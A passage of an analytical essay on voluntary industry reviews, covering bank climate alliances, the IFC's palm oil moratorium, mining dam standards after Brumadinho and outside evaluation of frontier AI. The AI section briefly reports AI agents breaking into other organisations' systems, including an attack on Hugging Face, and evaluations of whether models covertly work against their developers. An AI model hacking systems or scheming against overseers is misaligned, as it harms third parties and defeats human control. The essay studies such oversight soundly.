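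The American banks gave no official reasons for leaving. Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) noted that some American lawmakers had accused members of breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree on whom they will serve. An article on Changemakr Asia, based on more than 80 interviews in banks, campaign groups and oil and gas companies, disputes that politics was the main cause. It concludes that the banks "didn't need much of a push" because such alliances had never made much business sense.

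Both explanations are probably right. Membership improved a bank's ratings and required few changes to its loans, but the bank had little reason to stay once membership could bring a lawsuit or an angry letter from Congress. Given the timing, politics probably triggered the departures, but the dispute of 2022 shows that several members were ready to leave over enforcement when Joe Biden was still president. The alliance lasted about four and a half years, short of even the five-year mark for a durable change.

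### Coal lending to 2025

Total bank finance for coal has hardly changed since the alliance began. Urgewald's *Still Banking on Coal* (2026), from a German campaign group, counted $114 billion in loans and underwriting in 2022, $120 billion in 2023, $115 billion in 2024 and $118 billion in 2025. The figures for individual countries, which come from Canadian Mining Journal's *Coal bank financing holds near $117 billion despite pledges*, changed much more:

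| Banks based in | Change in annual coal finance, 2022 to 2025 | Amount in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | −46% | $2.6 billion |
| Malaysia | −88% | $92 million |
| United States | +23% | $16.7 billion |
| China | +8% | $75 billion |
| Indonesia | +64% | $2.3 billion |

The Malaysian figure fits the case for exclusions well, since four of the country's largest lenders adopted coal restrictions between 2020 and 2022. But these figures are totals, with no comparison of loans to the same company, so part of the fall could reflect weaker demand for credit.

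The American increase of about $3.1 billion was larger than the European cut of $2.2 billion. The two groups of banks may have lent to different companies, so this does not prove that American banks replaced European ones. Replacement is clearer in Indonesia, where domestic banks helped fund coal companies that international lenders with restrictive policies increasingly avoided. As with dams, local lending can weaken the effect of a foreign lender's refusal.

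Chinese banks supplied 62 per cent of all coal finance in these four years, nearly all of it to Chinese companies. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate that banks which adopted exclusions had once supplied 60 per cent of the industry's debt. The market may have shifted towards China, but the two counts also cover different companies and deals. Green and Vallee acknowledge that their data probably leave out some loans, such as those made by a single bank. Their finding that borrowers struggled to replace lost credit may therefore apply mainly to companies that depended on international banks.

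Barclays's coal policy was precisely worded and among the strictest on paper, yet the bank's annual coal finance rose by 34 per cent to $1.6 billion between 2022 and 2025. The policy allowed more than its score suggests. Until 2025, Barclays refused general loans only to companies that earned more than half of their revenue from coal. The limit then fell to 30 per cent and will fall to 10 per cent in 2030. In 2024 the bank could still lend to a company that earned 40 per cent of its revenue from coal. Urgewald also counts finance for companies all along the coal supply chain.

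The world's 65 largest banks provided $906 billion for fossil fuels in 2025, 8 per cent more than in 2024, and only 26 of them reduced their support, according to a report by campaign groups summarised in Terra Daily's *Banks ramped up fossil fuel investment in 2025*. The alliance closed in the last quarter of the year, so its closure cannot explain much of the increase. It is too early to say whether former members have increased their lending more than banks that never joined. *State of the Banking Transition 2026*, published on 13 October 2026 by the London School of Economics' TPI Centre, reviewed 36 large banks and found them still at an early stage in supporting the move to a low-carbon economy.

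Some banks have also abandoned their exclusions. Common Dreams' *Voluntary Pledges 'Aren’t Working,' Report Shows* (2026) quotes the Rainforest Action Network, one of the groups behind the count of fossil fuel finance, as saying that JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs had replaced their bans on coal and Arctic projects with case-by-case checks. By the groups' count, 12 of the 15 North American banks they studied no longer had any meaningful commitment on fossil fuels. JPMorgan's old exclusion had not prevented its coal finance from rising 45 per cent between 2022 and 2025. A commercial bank's managers can usually change lending policy without outside approval, whereas the World Bank needs its owner governments' agreement to end its exclusion of oil and gas production.

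## From 2009: the palm oil and mine waste reviews

In August 2009, following a complaint, World Bank president Robert Zoellick wrote to campaigners that the IFC would approve no new palm oil investments until it had a strategy for the industry. The halt lasted 19 months, while the World Bank Group reviewed its part in the industry. In 2019, after a mine waste dam collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil, the mining industry helped set up a review of such dams. The two reviews used different means to hold lenders and companies to their promises.

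### A complaint about palm oil loans

Wilmar trades and refines palm oil and owns plantations in Indonesia and Malaysia. In July 2007, 19 organisations complained about it to the IFC's Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO). The Forest Peoples Programme, a British campaign group, led the complaint with two Indonesian organisations. They alleged that Wilmar's companies had illegally used fire to clear land, felled primary forest, planted without the required permits and seized indigenous peoples' land.

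The IFC made four investments in Wilmar between 2003 and 2008. Two supported trade in crude palm oil and two paid for a refinery in Ukraine. IFC staff put the trade finance in grade C, the lowest for risk, and the refinery in grade B, without assessing the plantations in either case. But the loans also supported the plantations, because a bigger refinery needs more crude palm oil.

The audit, CAO (2009), concluded that the IFC had broken its own standards. The IFC had known about the Indonesian industry's social and environmental problems for more than twenty years but had never written a strategy, and without one "deal making prevailed". The auditors found that commercial pressure had influenced the grades that determined how much staff had to check. Private banks that follow the Equator Principles face the same pressure when they grade projects.

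CAO decided on 4 September 2008 that the complaint merited an audit, but the IFC still approved its fourth Wilmar investment, a loan to expand the refinery, that October. On 14 August 2009, eight weeks after the date of the audit, the IFC changed its procedures so that the grade for trade finance had to reflect everything the client company owned, including plantations. According to CAO's *Audit Monitoring Report* (2010), this settled one of the audit's ten conclusions. The other nine were still open in April 2010.

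### What the moratorium stopped

On 14 August, campaigners asked Zoellick for a moratorium, and he replied two weeks later (Zoellick, 2009). The IFC has since dated the suspension to September, when it became news. At the time, the IFC had $132 million invested in palm oil, according to a Reuters report that the Malaysian Palm Oil Board reposted. Zoellick also ordered a review of these investments, as Mongabay's *World Bank's IFC suspends lending to palm oil companies* (2009) reported.

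Zoellick's letter covered only the IFC. In November, Accountability Counsel (2009), a legal group, and its allies pointed out that the World Bank was still funding palm oil in Papua New Guinea through its loans to governments. Zoellick extended the moratorium to those loans on 25 November.

The moratorium stopped new approvals but not payments on loans that the IFC had already approved. In January 2010 the IFC paid $47.5 million to Wilmar's refinery company. CAO gives the two refinery loans as $17.5 million and $45 million, so the share that the IFC paid out during the moratorium was:

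47.5 ÷ (17.5 + 45) = 76 per cent

CAO later found that the IFC had made this payment without making sure that the company had met the loan's supply chain conditions. The IFC still held most of the money at that point and could have insisted that the company meet them. A moratorium that also covered payments would have used that power, although it might have breached the IFC's own loan contracts.

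### The consultation and the new conditions

The IFC expected to finish its strategy by February 2010 but took more than a year longer. The consultation included nine meetings with more than 2,500 people from 30 countries (World Bank Group 2011). World Bank Group staff ran it and wrote the result, so companies and campaigners could comment but, unlike the dam commissioners, did not negotiate the text. In slides for the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, the industry's main certification scheme, Hamilton said on the Group's behalf that criticism had weakened its "license to operate". Hamilton also said that 99 per cent of stakeholders had asked the Group to stay involved, but people who wanted it to leave the industry had less reason to attend.

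The Group's main argument for returning was that oil palm needs little land. It estimated that the world would need another 28 million tonnes of vegetable oil a year by 2020, which would take 6.3 million hectares of oil palm or 42 million of soybeans, nearly seven times as much. But the comparison leaves out what grew on the land before, and much of the dispute was about plantations that had replaced forest or drained peat.

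The framework ended the moratorium on 1 April 2011. Before investing, World Bank and IFC staff would jointly assess a country's land rights and government, and the IFC would screen each project for risk. The IFC would not support any plantation that converted carbon-rich peatland, and would apply similar considerations to carbon-rich primary tropical forest. It would favour smallholders and already degraded land. The World Bank Group left the question of free, prior and informed consent to later revisions of its general standards, so for the time being indigenous peoples had a right only to consultation.

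World Growth International, a lobby group that defended the palm oil industry, objected even to these conditions. But Mongabay's *Palm oil lobby attacks World Bank's new social and environmental safeguards* (2011) noted that Indonesia's largest palm oil company, Golden Agri Resources, had recently adopted a forest policy that went further than the framework and required consent from communities. The company expected an "immaterial" effect on profits, so at least one large producer could probably have met the IFC's terms at little cost.

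### Why the IFC stopped lending

The IFC had promised to return to palm oil selectively, but for several years it hardly invested. In April 2013, Forest Peoples Programme's *The World Bank's palm oil policy* (2013) reported that the IFC's investments in large palm oil companies had "virtually stopped", with three requests under consideration. According to CAO's *Compliance Monitoring Report* (2018), the IFC processed no new palm oil investments between April 2016 and May 2018. That period began five years after the 2011 framework, so the change in approvals lasted well beyond the moratorium. The framework has lasted even longer, and the IFC still described it as its guide to the industry in February 2026.

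The IFC probably began retreating from palm oil out of caution. Forest Peoples Programme says that the IFC sold its many other palm oil investments in Southeast Asia almost as soon as the audit began, long before the new conditions existed. The audit had embarrassed the IFC, and managers could be sure of not repeating the mistake if they avoided palm oil altogether.

The conditions seem to have helped keep lending low. CAO understood that staff had applied the new screens to proposed investments, so the IFC was still considering proposals, but none passed. Forest Peoples Programme says that the restrictions discouraged the World Bank Group from applying the same approach to other crops, which suggests that staff found them hard to satisfy. Companies may also have stopped asking the IFC for finance. Wilmar repaid its refinery loan early, in July 2013, and the IFC was by its own account a relatively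 small source of finance for the industry. Only the IFC's files on the proposals it dropped could show how much each cause contributed.

Two years without a new investment is a good record if the aim was to keep the IFC out of harmful plantations, but a failure if, as the World Bank Group said in 2011, the aim was to finance better ones. The lack of new IFC investment also had little effect on the industry's total investment, since $132 million was a small sum for a business with plantations on three continents.

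Lending could continue without going through the screens. By 2013 the IFC was looking for ways to fund the industry through banks and other financial intermediaries, and nobody had explained how the framework would apply to them. In *World Bank investments in Palm Oil may undermine EU decisions*, Dewi, Heroepoetri and colleagues (2018) objected to $100 million for an Indonesian company building a wafer and biscuit factory. They asked the IFC to show that all the factory's palm oil would come from sustainable sources, and wanted the moratorium back. The factory may have been a good investment, but like the refinery in Ukraine, it raised the question of how far along the supply chain a lender has to look.

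The results for villagers depended on whether Wilmar stayed in mediation. In West Kalimantan, CAO's mediators helped the company and local communities reach a settlement in late 2008. CAO's *Indonesia*, its record of the case, lists access to land that Wilmar had not yet planted, compensation for households and money for community projects. The parties had carried out most of the settlement by 2013. In Jambi, on Sumatra, a confrontation on another Wilmar plantation in 2011 ended with the demolition of people's homes. Mediation began there too, but Wilmar sold the plantation in April 2013 and the new owners refused to continue. By the time CAO finished investigating in 2016, the IFC no longer had a contract with Wilmar and took no action on the case. As at the Ilisu dam in Turkey, the lender lost its influence over what happened to local people when the financing ended.

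### Brumadinho

Mines crush large amounts of rock to extract a little metal. The rest is a wet mixture of sand and mud called tailings, which companies pump behind a dam. They usually raise the dam in stages as the mine produces more waste. The dam has to hold for as long as the waste is there, including after the mine closes. In the cheapest design, the "upstream" method, each new stage rests partly on earlier tailings. If those tailings are wet and loose, they can suddenly behave like a liquid and stop supporting the dam.

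On 25 January 2019, an upstream tailings dam collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho that belonged to Vale, a Brazilian company. The mud buried the mine's offices and canteen before running into the valley. *International Council on Mining and Metals releases tailings progress report* puts the death toll at 272. Vale had already stopped using the dam, and inspectors it had hired from the German firm TÜV SÜD had declared it stable a few months earlier. Another upstream dam, at a mine Vale owned jointly with BHP, had killed 19 people in 2015.

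Three organisations convened the Global Tailings Review: the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), the trade body that grew out of the mining companies' earlier review; the UN Environment Programme; and the Principles for Responsible Investment, an association of investors. Bruno Oberle, a former head of Switzerland's environment agency, was the independent chair. The review published its standard in August 2020, about 18 months after the disaster, whereas the palm oil complaint had taken almost four years to produce a framework.

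The mine waste review's conveners included the body whose member companies would have to follow the standard. When the standard was published, those companies committed to dates for meeting it. The dam commission had no such commitment from the governments that built most dams. But because the mining companies took part, the text had to be acceptable to them.

The parties disagreed most about what to forbid. Campaign groups wanted to ban new upstream dams and any new dam close above people's homes. The standard allows both if the company manages the risk, whereas Brazil banned upstream dams by law. The standard also says a company whose new dam may affect indigenous peoples' rights must "work to obtain" their consent, which is weaker than requiring consent.

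The Global Tailings Review's *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* has 77 requirements under 15 principles, according to Mining Indaba's *Safer, smarter, stronger* (2025). Companies must appoint a senior executive to answer for each dam's safety and an "engineer of record" to confirm that the dam matches its design. They must also plan for emergencies and have outside experts review the dam. The standard's disclosure rules are meant to help the public hold companies to account without forcing them to reveal confidential business information.

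### Investors ask where the dams are

After Brumadinho, investors realised they did not know how many tailings dams were owned by the companies they had invested in. In April 2019 a group led by the Church of England Pensions Board and Sweden's public pension funds asked several hundred listed companies to publish details of every dam. The answers went into a public database, which opened in January 2020 with more than 1,700 dams and gave investors and nearby residents a list that few governments could have provided.

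The investors then tracked which companies had adopted the standard. In a Church of England tally, 77 companies, making up about 52 per cent of the listed mining industry by market value, had committed to it. Another 36 were considering the standard or using a Canadian one, which brought the total to 64 per cent. The investors also published the names of 126 smaller companies that had not yet confirmed they would adopt it. Market value can be a misleading measure of safety, because a small company's dam can kill as many people as a large one's. The tally also excludes government-owned and privately owned mines.

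Publicly naming a company does it little harm unless an investor, bank or insurer responds. Norway's sovereign wealth fund went further in May 2020, when it excluded Vale because of two dam collapses, but this was before the standard existed. A bank could apply pressure before a dam collapses by writing the standard into a loan contract, so that a company that missed its deadline would have to fix the dam or pay more interest.

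### The deadlines of 2023 and 2025

ICMM's members set the deadlines by how much harm a dam would do if it failed, regardless of how likely it was to fail. Dams in the two worst classes, "extreme" and "very high", had to conform by August 2023 and all the others by August 2025. The investors counted 238 of the members' dams among those with the worst consequences. According to Mining Weekly's *ICMM members to reveal progress on implementing tailings standard in August*, members also had to publish the status of each of these dams by 5 August 2023 and, for any that did not conform, a dated plan for closing the gaps.

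Many did miss the second deadline. Engineering News' *ICMM report shows full GISTM conformance lagging* gives the result for 2025: of the members' 836 facilities, 67 per cent conformed in full and 33 per cent in part. In numbers of facilities, that is about:

0.67 × 836 = 560 in full, and 836 − 560 = 276 in part

The African share was slightly lower, at 62 per cent of 115 facilities. ICMM said full conformance was taking longer than it had expected.

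These figures are hard to interpret because "in part" could describe a dam that meets 76 of the 77 requirements or one that meets far fewer. The figures also come from the companies' own disclosures, according to Dodgson in *ICMM publishes report on members' collective progress towards full conformance with GISTM*. Reporting a gap goes against a company's interest, so the figure of 276 is probably more reliable than the figure of 560.

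Companies do seem to have changed how they manage the dams. Cartwright credits the standard with greater board attention to tailings, more independent review and better monitoring. In the same conference paper, he warns that conformance is not the end point, because the dams and the conditions around them keep changing. Some of the improvement would surely have happened anyway, since no mining company wanted a disaster like Vale's and Brazil had changed its law. A fair test would compare the dams of companies that adopted the standard with those of similar companies that did not.

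Even then, the most important result would be hard to detect, because these dams rarely fail. Suppose each of the 836 facilities had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a deadly collapse each year. The chance that all of them would get through five years safely is:

0.9999^(836 × 5) = 66 per cent

If the standard halved the risk, the chance of five years without a disaster would rise to 81 per cent. That outcome would be likely even if the standard had no effect, so it would be weak evidence that the standard had worked.

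### Who checks

The inspectors who declared the Brumadinho dam stable worked for the company that owned it. The standard's credibility therefore depends heavily on who checks companies' claims, and the conveners left much of that checking to a permanent body that did not yet exist. That body, the Global Tailings Management Institute, is meant to oversee conformance and independent audits. It announced its first board of directors in August 2025, the month of the last deadline, after companies had spent five years reporting on themselves.

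The board includes people from different sides, but its two senior members have worked in or for the mining industry. According to *Global Tailings Management Institute introduces inaugural board of directors*, the chair is Mark Cutifani, a former chief executive of Anglo American, and his deputy is a senior executive at AECOM, a consultancy that works on mine waste. These ties don't discredit the board, since most people who understand these dams have worked for mining companies, but the institute will have to earn trust by how it treats large companies that fall short. An auditor who chooses which dams to visit and publishes the bad results would be a real improvement on the arrangements at Brumadinho.

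### Deadlines, disclosure and a permanent body

The palm oil framework had rules but no dates or targets, so nobody could say in 2016 that the IFC had missed anything. In 2018 the complainants were still asking for an evaluation of whether its tools worked. The tailings standard had two dates and a list of dams, so anyone could see that a third of the dams were late. The other two-thirds reportedly met every requirement on time, even though there was no penalty for missing the dates. A deadline may work fairly well without a penalty if the companies chose it themselves and have to report on each site.

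The moratorium gave the IFC a reason to write new rules quickly, because it could not resume lending to the palm oil industry until it had done so. It would have had much less reason to finish a strategy if it had promised one while continuing to lend. This pressure ended when the framework was published.

Disclosure had more effect in the mining case because the companies published information about named dams. In the palm oil case, the IFC commissioned a consultant to review Wilmar's Indonesian plantations, but the complainants said in 2018 that they had never received the results despite repeated requests. They could not check whether Wilmar had improved, or use the findings to press its new lenders.

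The palm oil case's main advantage was that a permanent body, CAO, handled it. CAO existed before the complaint, so villagers and campaigners had somewhere to take it, and CAO remained after the moratorium ended. It kept its audit open until March 2013, when it decided that the IFC's response was substantial enough. The dam commission and Salim's review had both closed after reporting, which left the lenders mostly judging their own progress. But CAO cannot give the IFC orders. In 2018 it closed the Jambi case because the IFC no longer had an investment in the company, even though CAO found that the IFC had only partly dealt with its findings.

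The mining institute has a harder task, because it oversees many companies and was not there when they made their promises. We can judge it once it has found a large member's dam unsafe and the company has had time to respond. The standard turned five in August 2025 with its backers still in place. By the time it turns ten in 2030, a fall in metal prices may have tested whether companies keep paying for the safety of dams that earn them nothing.

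## 2023 to 2026: voluntary review of frontier AI

Since 2023 the companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have repeatedly promised to let outsiders check their work. "Review" can mean several things in this industry. A company can assess the dangers of its own models and publish a risk report. It can let an external evaluator test its models or check its safety practices. Governments can ask scientists to summarise what researchers know. In a sector review, supporters and opponents of the industry would together examine its record and recommend standards. By December 2026 there were many risk reports and tests, and the United Nations had a scientific panel, but nobody had set up a sector review.

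### Risk reports and outside tests

In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a risk report with a section on AI that automates AI research. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed the section and did not think it adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, its framing and how it divided up the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The review shows that an outsider can publish an unfavourable opinion of a company that gives it access, but it does not show that Anthropic's conclusion was wrong.

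METR does much of this work. METR's *Featured Research* lists six reviews and investigations between late October 2025 and August 2026, four of them about Anthropic alone. METR accepts no payment for the work, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

One of the six covered several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. METR also surveyed 349 technical staff about how they used AI at work. It wrote a private report for each company and a public report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report. This is the closest thing yet to a review of the whole industry. However, it examined only one danger, that AI agents might intentionally cause harm inside the company that built them, and METR alone drew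 the conclusions.

Companies tend to define outside testing narrowly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. An evaluator who starts from the company's claims may never examine dangers those claims don't cover. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that surveys AI companies, that the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had helped check its models for key risks.

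Even a government tester can lack the time or access to finish its checks. Britain's AI Security Institute found a "universal jailbreak", a general method for getting round a model's safeguards, after six hours of expert work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

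Better access would not solve everything, because the science of evaluation is weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative about other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less accurate as evaluators move from testing a single model to testing several agents working together. Unlike dam inspectors, who know what a failing dam looks like, AI evaluators may have to look for behaviour that nobody has seen before.

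### Is there a sector review?

Days before a UN summit on AI in Geneva in July 2026, the UN's 40-member scientific panel warned that evidence about AI might reach governments too late for them to use it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, distinguishes scientific panels, which provide a knowledge base for decisions without recommending what governments should do, from bodies that set norms. It says a practical obstacle is that researchers who study digital technologies often cannot get data from the companies, whereas climate scientists have rich data.

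The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July as a forum for discussion among governments, companies, researchers and civil society. *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026), written by three members of an Asian AI safety group, proposed making the Dialogue more useful by putting named people in charge of a few topics, setting a regular reporting cycle, and creating a permanent group on catastrophic risks that could commission independent technical assessments. Such a group would have some of the features of a sector review but, being permanent, would not have to finish and report by a set date.

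Judging by its name, the AI for Good Global Commission looks the most like a sector review. Its chairs are Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and the head of the software company Salesforce, Marc Benioff. It held its first meeting in Geneva that same week. According to IT-Online's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026), its more than 40 founding members include heads of state, chief executives and leaders of UN agencies. InfoCom's *Η ITU εγκαινιάζει παγκόσμια επιτροπή για την υπεύθυνη ανάπτυξη της AI* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies whose executives are members. The commission will meet once a year and work on trust in AI, access to it and its use in addressing social problems.

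The commission does not meet most of the definition. It has no end date, and its mandate is to find practical ways to spread the benefits of AI, not to judge the developers' record. It also leaves out the industry's critics. Stokel-Walker reports that it has no members from civil society or universities, and that an open letter complained about this. The World Commission on Dams, by contrast, gave seats to people who had protested against dams. The American and Chinese governments are also absent, although most frontier developers are based in those countries.

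The commission's founders modelled it on the UN's Broadband Commission of 2010, which suggests they had an advocacy body in mind. Stokel-Walker points out that a quarter of the world's population is still offline after 15 years of the Broadband Commission's advocacy, but that isn't a fair measure of failure, since nobody knows how many people would be offline without it.

Other efforts have only some parts of a sector review. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency behind the summit, adopted a standard in March 2025 for benchmarking the large models on which other AI products are built, but writing a standard does not require examining the industry's past conduct. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation that does examine conduct, but the regulator runs it alone. A public appeal such as the Pacing the Frontier letter can call for a review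 but does not carry one out.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models before release to find weaknesses, to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make a model work) from theft, and to report publicly on what the models could do. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

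*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric for the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over 50 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company with excellent security gets zero if it publishes nothing about it, and companies have good reasons not to publish details that would help a thief. The rubric is more reliable for promises to report publicly, because failing to publish a report breaks the promise. The rubric also cannot show whether the pledge led a high-scoring company to change anything.

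The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding than the White House commitments, which had mostly been promises to test, protect and report. The sixteen Seoul signatories, including one company from China, agreed to publish a safety framework, to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level.

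*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve companies that had published frameworks by then against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The companies scored between 8 and 35 per cent. Most had not specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, so it would be hard to prove that they had broken the most important promise made at Seoul. Unlike the White House study, this one graded what companies had written, so its scores don't show how well they follow their frameworks. Criteria from aviation or nuclear power may also require more precise probabilities than anyone can yet give for AI.

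The Future of Life Institute graded seven companies more broadly in July 2025, using public information as well as its survey. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it is not a neutral judge. But all three assessments found large differences between companies that had often made the same promises.

### A promise withdrawn and a promise added

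Anthropic had made the clearest promise to stop. Under its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it would pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy without that pledge, and it no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. One reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one company may do little for safety if a less careful rival takes its place. But all the leading companies could make the same argument, and then none would pause. The new policy relies more on publishing risk reports, such as the one METR criticised.

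In September Anthropic also pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a matching pledge on 12 September. That summer, both companies had admitted that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Negotiations followed over what evaluators could publish. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies sought significant control over publication because they feared reports would leak trade secrets. On 15 October Anthropic announced its terms with METR. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators.

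| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices; six staff have roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff it can talk to and can withhold some information |
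| METR at OpenAI | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run using reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | One training run; the scope of a second assessment is still open |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for unintended behaviour; six weeks | Selected models only; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

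Anthropic's terms with METR come fairly close to its pledge. Anthropic cannot veto findings about risks, incidents or its own practices, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed. But these are the best terms Anthropic offers. It is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the section on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier, so Anthropic could stop it from publishing an unfavourable review. Anthropic has said it may expand SecureBio's rights later.

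OpenAI's terms are further from what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the programme "much more restrictive" than employee-level access. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that the pilots are short, that the evaluators cannot read internal Slack messages, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled watching evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access. He wrote that when he asked colleagues why, given Altman's public promise, "nobody had a good answer."

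The restrictions on talking to staff probably matter most. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal. This protects OpenAI from rumours. But because OpenAI chooses who attends the interview and decides whether to confirm what was said, a worried employee who is the only witness to a mistake has little reason to speak.

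Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) went further and argued that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what outsiders could examine. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) That is a fair description of the terms, but the pilots are still an improvement on what came before. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, or:

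3 × 6 = 18 person-days

If Apollo's six people work full time for four months of about 20 working days, they will have:

6 × 4 × 20 = 480 person-days

Apollo's agreement also bars OpenAI from demanding a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. More time should reduce that problem, at least for the questions Apollo is allowed to ask.

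Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions its staff will work under, so readers can take them into account when judging its eventual report. Transluce and OpenAI intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. That information could show whether evaluation changes anything, which the first six-week assessment cannot show.

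Evaluators' other business with the companies is a separate problem. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly refused. Even so, an evaluator that a company might want to buy has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

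### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, though the signatories acknowledge in it that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

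Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unauthorised hacking, to set up an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works, to hire an external auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee receive the reports and see that the company fixes any faults. The board committee is useful because it lets the auditor report to someone other than the managers under audit. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass audits that measured different things.

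After the accord, on 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the force will consult companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, and publish a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (about 1 February 2027). The broad consultation and deadline resemble those of a sector review, but officials will write the report, and their task includes keeping America ahead in AI.

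The accord got its first deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for the standards, so the auditors may help to write better standards, but a company could also hire an auditor and then agree on standards that it already meets.

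ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has presented its November pilots as support for its commitments under the accord. Zvi noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's earlier pledge of employee-level access. The accord calls for an auditor but does not mention that level of access, so a company can comply with it without meeting the earlier pledge.

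### What has become law

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has legally required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply, and the code also calls for independent external evaluation in many cases. Meta refused to sign the code but is still subject to the Act.

Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. This made a version of the Seoul promise binding. Each company still writes its own framework, but the state can fine it for not having one or not following it. California has also provided for a registry of auditors, which can help a company or a court tell who is qualified but does not by itself ensure that an auditor sees anything important.

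Illinois has gone further by requiring annual audits from 2028. This addresses the accord's main weakness, because a company will not be able to cancel an audit when it becomes inconvenient. But audits are voluntary until then, and models may change a great deal in the meantime.

States can also act after something has gone wrong. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI has not yet had a chance to answer these claims in court. A lawsuit can compel a company to hand over internal messages that an embedded evaluator could only request.

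### Who pays for frontier AI

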